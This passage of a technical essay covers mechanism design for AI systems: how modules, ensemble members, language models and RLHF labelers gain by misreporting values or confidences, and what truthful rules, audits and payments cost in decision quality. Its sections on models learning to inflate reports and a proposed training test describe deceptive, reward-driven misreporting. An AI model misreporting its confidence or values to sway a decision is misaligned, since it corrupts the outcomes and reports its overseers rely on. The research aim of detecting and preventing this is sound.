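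| Compensation and score | Yes | 0.007 | 2.1% |
| Audited pivot scoring | Yes | 0.014 | 0.8% |

Both schemes that cancelled the selection benefit nearly eliminated exaggeration. The simpler one led to exactly the selection that the initial confidences implied on 92.5% of questions, compared with 85.5% for the other. Because the models could look up the payoff of each report, the experiment shows that they respond to a visible incentive to be honest, but not that they could find the honest report without the table.

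Zhou and colleagues then used a program to pick the most profitable report for each model. With exact calculations, both schemes produced honest reports. Random errors in the calculations changed the selection in 11.2% of cases under audited pivot scoring and 18.6% under the simpler scheme. When the designer misjudged the selection benefit by 5%, the correct selection survived about 15% of the time under the simpler scheme and still only 46.5% under audited pivot scoring.

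The program also showed that good calibration does not prevent misreporting. The best-calibrated of the three kinds of model had the largest gap between belief and report under the scoring rule alone. Zhou and colleagues caution that this does not mean it is inherently more strategic, since the gap depends partly on how far its beliefs were from the cutoff.

Infrequent audits could make the scheme hard to learn from. With a 10% chance of auditing each answer, more than half of the rounds had no audit, and the payments varied 15 to 30 times as much as with full auditing. That doesn't affect a program that calculates average payoffs, but a component that learned from the payments it received would need far more experience. The guarantee also assumes that components do not collude, do not plan beyond the current round and cannot change their answers to suit the payment.

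### A more direct test

The experiments so far cover only small learners, whose rewards shaped their reports, and language models, which merely read about their rewards. A more direct test would train ordinary components on their own rewards, let them report any number, and measure both the report and the true value.

The simulated rabbit would be a good first test for exaggeration. FindFood and AvoidWolf could each learn two sets of numbers. The first would be estimates of the module's future reward, learned only from observed returns. The second would be the reports sent to the sum rule, which training would adjust to raise the module's own reward. With only 15,625 situations, the experimenter could calculate the true values for whatever policy the rabbit was following. Comparing the estimates with the true values would show error, and comparing the reports with the estimates would show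 misreporting.

The earlier gradient calculation predicts that each module would overstate the moves it rates highest and understate the others. It also predicts that these effects would partly cancel if both modules learned at the same speed, so the experimenter should vary the speeds. In a comparison run, both modules could receive the rabbit's overall score as their reward. Their reports might still drift from the estimates, because the reward would depend only on the decision, but the drift should no longer favour one module's goal over the other's.

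Members of an ensemble normally share the same task, so a test for exaggeration would need to introduce a conflict between them, such as by rewarding each member whenever the system picks the action that member favours. Other members could train on accuracy alone. If both groups started with the same estimates, any systematic difference in their reports would come from the reward.

A version for language models could keep the frozen answers and beliefs that Zhou and colleagues used, but replace the description of the payoff with training. The model would receive a reward whenever the coordinator selected its answer, and its instructions would never mention selection. The experimenter could then ask for its confidence on new questions when nothing depended on the answer. If its reports were still inflated while a separate measure of its beliefs remained accurate, the training would have taught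 it to exaggerate.

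## What truthful rules cost in the quality of decisions

Preventing exaggeration can harm decisions more than the exaggeration itself. In the running example, the best possible total is 20. The table shows the total under several rules, with honest reports unless noted.

| Rule | Average total true value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20 | 0 |
| Sum with Clarke payments | 20 | 0 |
| Majority vote on a random pair | 18 | 2 |
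| Sum, B reports (0, 0, 10) | 17 | 3 |
| Borda lottery | 16.9 | 3.1 |
| Random action, ignoring all reports | 16.3 | 3.7 |
| Random dictatorship | 15.3 | 4.7 |
| Sum, A multiplies its report by 4 | 12 | 8 |

Random dictatorship does worse than ignoring the reports, because it never picks the compromise y. It would beat the sum rule only if A's exaggeration succeeded in more than 58% of such decisions. The vote on a random pair would match the sum rule, with an average of 18, if A's exaggeration succeeded in a quarter of them.

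If reports must instead lie between 0 and 10, B and C can both report (0, 0, 10), and A cannot stop z from being chosen. This is a Nash equilibrium with a total of 17, so tolerating exaggeration lowers the total by 3. The vote on a random pair would then raise the total by only 1, and random dictatorship would lower it further.

### One strategic labeler

The most direct study of this trade-off, *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), concerns people rather than learned components. It examines RLHF, a common way of training language models. Human labelers pick one output from each pair they are shown, and the training fits a reward to their choices. Each of k labelers has their own preferences about how the final model should behave, and may answer falsely to influence it. The goal is to maximize the total value to all the labelers.

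In a small example, each policy has two features. Policy a scores 1/2 on both, while policy b scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. One labeler values only the first feature and the other values only the second. If both answer honestly, a wins with a total reward of 1 to b's 3/4. If the first labeler pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the reported total for a falls to 1/2, so b wins and the first labeler gets 3/4 instead of 1/2. A method that maximises the reward of the worst-off labeler can be manipulated by the same kind of lie.

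Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under a method that maximises a cautious estimate of total reward. Suppose four labelers each value one policy at just under 2.5, and a fifth values only the alternative, at 0.01. The alternative also has a feature that nobody cares about, and the method allows weights of up to 10. If the fifth labeler claims the maximum weight for that feature, they slightly outweigh the other four combined. The method then chooses the alternative, and the total true value falls from almost 10 to 0.01.

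The example works only if the honest labelers' preferences are weak compared with the largest permitted report. If each of the four had given the largest report, the fifth could not have outweighed them.

### Why truthful methods can lose so much

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k labelers, any strategyproof method without payments achieves at most 1/k of the best total in the worst case, so with three labelers it loses at least two thirds of that total.

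The proof turns a training method into a voting rule. It gives every action its own feature, so that a labeler's weights are simply values for the actions. Each labeler values their first choice at 1, their second at very slightly less, and everything else at almost nothing. If the training method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves two possibilities for a method that doesn't use chance:

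- One labeler is a dictator. Suppose the dictator's favourite is worthless to everyone else, while the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method picks an action with a total of about 1 when it could have had about k.
- Only two actions can ever win. All the labelers may then agree on a first and second choice that are both unavailable, and the method gets almost nothing.

In the proof for methods that use chance, each labeler has a different favourite but the same second choice. That second choice is worth about k in total, and every other action is worth about 1. Random dictatorship never picks the second choice because, like y, it is no labeler's favourite. A rule that draws a pair of actions will rarely include the second choice if there are many actions.

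This part of the proof relies on Gibbard's 1977 theorem, which covers only rules based on rankings. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013) note in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* that no such characterisation exists for truthful rules that also use voters' numerical scores. Hylland's theorem characterises the ones that respect unanimity, which must be random dictatorships.

The loss also depends on the number of actions. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen scale each voter's values to run from 0 to 1. With three actions and many voters, random dictatorship and the vote on a random pair each guarantee about half of the best total. The best truthful rule based on rankings guarantees between 61.6% and 64.1%. A truthful rule that also uses the numbers of a single random voter guarantees more than 66%, but no truthful rule can guarantee 94%. These guarantees do not fall towards zero as voters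 are added, so a system with three actions and fifty components can avoid a fiftyfold loss by using chance.

The vote on a random pair becomes less attractive as the number of actions grows. With 20 actions, the pair has only a one in ten chance of including the best one. The rule's guarantee is inversely proportional to the square of the number of actions, while random dictatorship's is inversely proportional to the number itself.

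### What random dictatorship guarantees

If no component assigns a negative value to any action, random dictatorship always secures at least 1/k of the best total. Let a* be the action with the highest total, and let vᵢ(a) be component i's value for action a. If the system draws component i, it takes i's favourite action, which is worth at least vᵢ(a*) to i. The other components' values can only add to this, so the total is at least vᵢ(a*). Each component has a 1/k chance of being drawn, so the average total is at least

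(1/k) × (v₁(a*) + … + vₖ(a*))

which is 1/k of the best total. In the running example, this guarantees only 6.7. The actual average is 15.3, because B and C share a favourite and the argument ignores what a favourite is worth to the other components.

Together with the worst case above, this means that no strategyproof rule that respects unanimity can offer a better guarantee in terms of k alone. *Revisiting the Distortion of Distributed Voting* (2023) finds a similar limit when k groups each put forward one option. If each group chose its own best option, picking one of these at random loses at most a factor of about k. Every other way of picking among them can also lose a factor of that order, even if the groups are honest. Much of the loss under random dictatorship therefore comes from using only the components' favourites.

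The guarantee fails when values can be negative. Suppose one action is worth −10 to A and 1 each to B and C, while another is worth 1 to A and nothing to the others. The first action's total is −8 and the second's is 1. Random dictatorship picks the first action two thirds of the time, so its average total is −5. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that the relative loss can be arbitrarily large when a minority cares strongly and a majority weakly prefers the opposite.

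AvoidWolf, which gets a reward of −1 for meeting the wolf, could have this problem. A designer could make all the values positive by adding a constant to each, without changing any component's preferences. But 1/k of the new total may still be far below the best total on the original scale.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove a more encouraging bound on the loss, which depends on how far the participants' preferences lie from the average. They estimated people's preferences from choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. On all four datasets, random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best total, and it lost less where majorities were larger.

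### When everyone exaggerates

The outcome of honest reporting is often the wrong standard for judging a truthful rule, because the system may be unable to achieve it. Wojtowicz and colleagues show this for ordinary RLHF. In the usual model of labelers' choices, a person with a mild preference picks their preferred answer only slightly more often than the other, while a person with a strong preference picks it nearly every time. A labeler can therefore exaggerate by always choosing their favourite, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that stronger exaggeration always benefits the labeler.

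Suppose two labelers mildly prefer answer 1 and choose it 60% of the time, while a third strongly prefers answer 2 and chooses answer 1 only 5% of the time. A model that matches their combined choices gives answer 1 about 42% of the time. If all three exaggerate as much as possible, this rises to 67%, and the model behaves as if it picked a labeler at random and gave that labeler's preferred answer, a rule called random dictatorship. If all the labelers would exaggerate anyway, openly adopting random dictatorship would not make decisions any worse.

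### A median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that avoids the k-fold loss under stronger assumptions. It has three steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weight for every feature from their choices, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, find the range of medians that these estimates allow.
3. Choose the policy that does best if the true medians are the least favourable ones in that range.

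They call this the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, after the maximum likelihood estimates in the first step.

The method assumes that a policy can set each feature independently, anywhere between its limits. Suppose one feature is brevity, and three labelers give it weights of −1, 2 and 5. The median is 2, so the best policy makes answers as brief as possible. If the third labeler claims a weight of 500, nothing changes, because only the sign of the median matters. In effect, the labelers decide each feature by majority vote, so none of them has a reason to lie.

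The actions in the running example don't meet this assumption, since choosing x rules out y and z. The proof of the k-fold loss uses actions of the same kind, so the two results don't conflict.

The method would be exactly strategyproof if labelers could report their weights directly, but it is only approximately so because the weights must be estimated from comparisons. A labeler whose true weight is slightly positive might appear to have a negative one, and can make that error less likely by exaggerating. With d features and n comparisons per labeler, a labeler can gain at most an amount proportional to √(d/n) by misreporting, ignoring logarithmic factors. The gain also depends on how much the comparisons reveal about every policy that might result. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, exaggeration that keeps the right sign does no harm here, because it only protects the sign from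 error.

The loss in total value, again ignoring constants and logarithms, is at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The first term comes from using the median instead of the mean, and the second from estimation error. With three labelers and ten features, the first term is 1.8, which is too large to be reassuring. With 100 labelers it falls to 0.3, but each labeler would have to make ten million comparisons to reduce the second term to 0.1.

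For the first term, the proof also assumes that the median weight approaches the mean as labelers are added. This is true only if the two are equal in the population, a condition missing from the proof. Suppose two thirds of labelers give a feature a weight of 1 and the rest give it −10. The median is 1 and the mean is about −2.7, however many labelers there are, so the method would maximise a feature that does harm on balance.

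### From labelers to learned components

The lower bound also applies to any components that have their own rewards and can choose what to report, because the proof requires only that the parties rank the actions differently, and its numbers could be Q-values. The guarantee for the median method is harder to transfer. FindFood and AvoidWolf are not random draws from a population, so there is no reason to expect the median of their weights to be close to the mean. Another obstacle is that the rabbit's four moves are mutually exclusive.

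Kleine Buening and colleagues rule out payments because they are often impractical, but the designer of a learned system can use Clarke payments or difference rewards. The k-fold loss therefore results from changing neither the rewards nor the payments.

### Rules that are nearly truthful

Many designers would accept a small incentive to misreport in return for better decisions. A rule is ε-approximately strategyproof if no participant can gain more than ε by misreporting. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) points out that this definition is useful only if values have limits. Otherwise, multiplying a participant's values by 1,000 would multiply its gain from misreporting by 1,000, and only a fully strategyproof rule could meet the condition.

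On a scale where each component's worst action is worth 0 and its best is worth 1, A gains 0.4 by inflating its report under the sum rule. With reports capped at 10, A gains nothing, B can gain 0.125 and C can gain 0.29. B's gain is small because y and z are worth almost the same to it. *Partial Strategyproofness* (2014) describes rules for assigning objects to people that show this pattern. Under these rules, reporting truthfully is best for anyone whose values for different objects are far enough apart, and anyone else can gain only a little by lying.

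A lie that gains the liar little can still cause the others a large loss. In the earlier example, the fifth labeler gained 0.01 and the others lost almost 10. Approximate strategyproofness therefore helps only if participants don't bother to pursue small gains. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) makes this criticism of such guarantees in general and proposes a stricter one, under which honesty is very likely to be a dominant strategy for everyone at once. People may ignore a gain of 1% because lying takes effort. But training a component on its own reward pushes it toward any consistent gain, although a small one may take a long time to have an effect or may disappear in the noise.

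### Safety in numbers

In a large group, one report seldom changes the result. *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact* (2019) calls a rule "strategyproof in the large" if the expected gain from misreporting approaches zero as the number of participants grows. In one method of dividing items such as places on courses, the possible gain shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of participants.

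A rule can also limit each report's influence by adding randomness. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010) analyses a rule that multiplies each action's total reported value by a constant, then uses softmax to choose an action at random. If values run from 0 to 1 and the constant is 0.05, nobody can gain more than 0.2 by misreporting. With 1,000 participants and three actions, the average value per participant is at most 0.2 below the best possible, and with 10,000 participants it is at most 0.03 below.

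With three components, the same rule barely improves on ignoring the reports. Once the values in the running example are rescaled, it picks x, y and z with probabilities of 32%, 34% and 34%. The average total is 16.4, compared with 16.3 for ignoring the reports.

According to *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013), limiting the influence of each report also has the drawback that any report, honest or not, is close to the best one a component can make. The rule removes most of the reward for exaggerating without adding any reward for accuracy, so a component would still need training on outcomes to keep its reports close to the truth.

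### Not knowing what the others will report

A component may also fail to exploit a rule because it doesn't have access to the other reports. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) tested this with more than 100,000 small neural networks. Each network acted for one voter in a group of 5 to 21, with three to six candidates. It received how much its voter valued each candidate and limited information about the election, such as which candidate in each pair a majority preferred. It then submitted a ranking, while everyone else voted honestly.

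How profitably the networks could manipulate the vote depended strongly on the voting rule. Even fairly small networks learned to manipulate the Borda count profitably when they knew only the majority preferences. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, was much more resistant, although a voter with full information could exploit it. Minimax, which picks the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest, was among the most resistant rules overall. Even the best networks could not profit from manipulating minimax when the voters' preferences came from positions on a plane.

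A designer who wants to avoid the loss in decision quality from a fully truthful rule could therefore choose one that is merely hard to exploit. But these networks trained on examples labelled with the best ranking to submit, which is easier than learning from rewards alone. The experiment also had only one strategic voter, and Holliday and colleagues do not establish how much the manipulation harms the group. Limited knowledge does not stop a component from exploiting a sum rule without a cap, because it needs to know only that larger numbers win.

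### An ensemble of a few similar models

Suppose five models have learned the same task, and each model's values differ from the group's average by at most δ. If the sum rule picks action a, no other action can exceed a by more than 2δ in any model's values, because no other action has a higher average value and each model differs from the average by at most δ on each action. A model can therefore gain at most 2δ by misreporting, even with only five models.

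By the same argument, a model that misreports its values to get an action it values more than *a* lowers the average value by at most 2δ. Random dictatorship also loses at most 2δ, because each model's highest-valued action is at least as good for that model as *a*. When the models nearly agree, both exaggeration and its prevention therefore reduce the average value only slightly. However, a loss of 2δ may be as large as the improvement the designer hoped to get by averaging several models' errors.

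Having several components doesn't protect a small ensemble from exaggeration, since one report out of five often decides a close choice. Uncertainty about the other reports probably gives little protection either. A model trained on similar data can use its own values to predict what the others will report, and repeated training lets it learn which exaggerations succeed. AvoidWolf, however, can't predict FindFood's report because it doesn't observe the food.

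The limit of 2δ depends on the models' rewards as well as their predictions. Five models may predict the same value for every action and still compete if training rewards each of them for having its own answer selected. Their rewards for a given outcome then differ widely, so their matching predictions no longer limit what they gain or how much damage they do.

### Measuring both losses

A designer can measure both losses in a particular system by extending the test proposed for the rabbit. The system would run under its existing rule twice, first with the components' honest estimates and then with reports trained on their own rewards. The drop in performance between the runs is the loss from tolerating exaggeration. To measure the loss from preventing it, the designer would apply a truthful rule to the honest estimates and compare the result with the first run.

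The designer should also search for the misreport that benefits each component most while the others' reports stay fixed. A large gain suggests that exaggeration could appear with longer training, even if none appeared in the first trial. But the size of the gain can't replace measuring the system's performance, since B gains only 1 from a misreport that lowers that performance by 3.

Performance should be measured by the whole system's goal, such as the rabbit's score, rather than by the sum of the modules' values, which depends on their units. An average may hide rare disasters, so the designer should compare the worst results as well. The average loss and the worst-case loss both depend on how much the components disagree, so the designer would need to measure both again after adding a module with a new goal.
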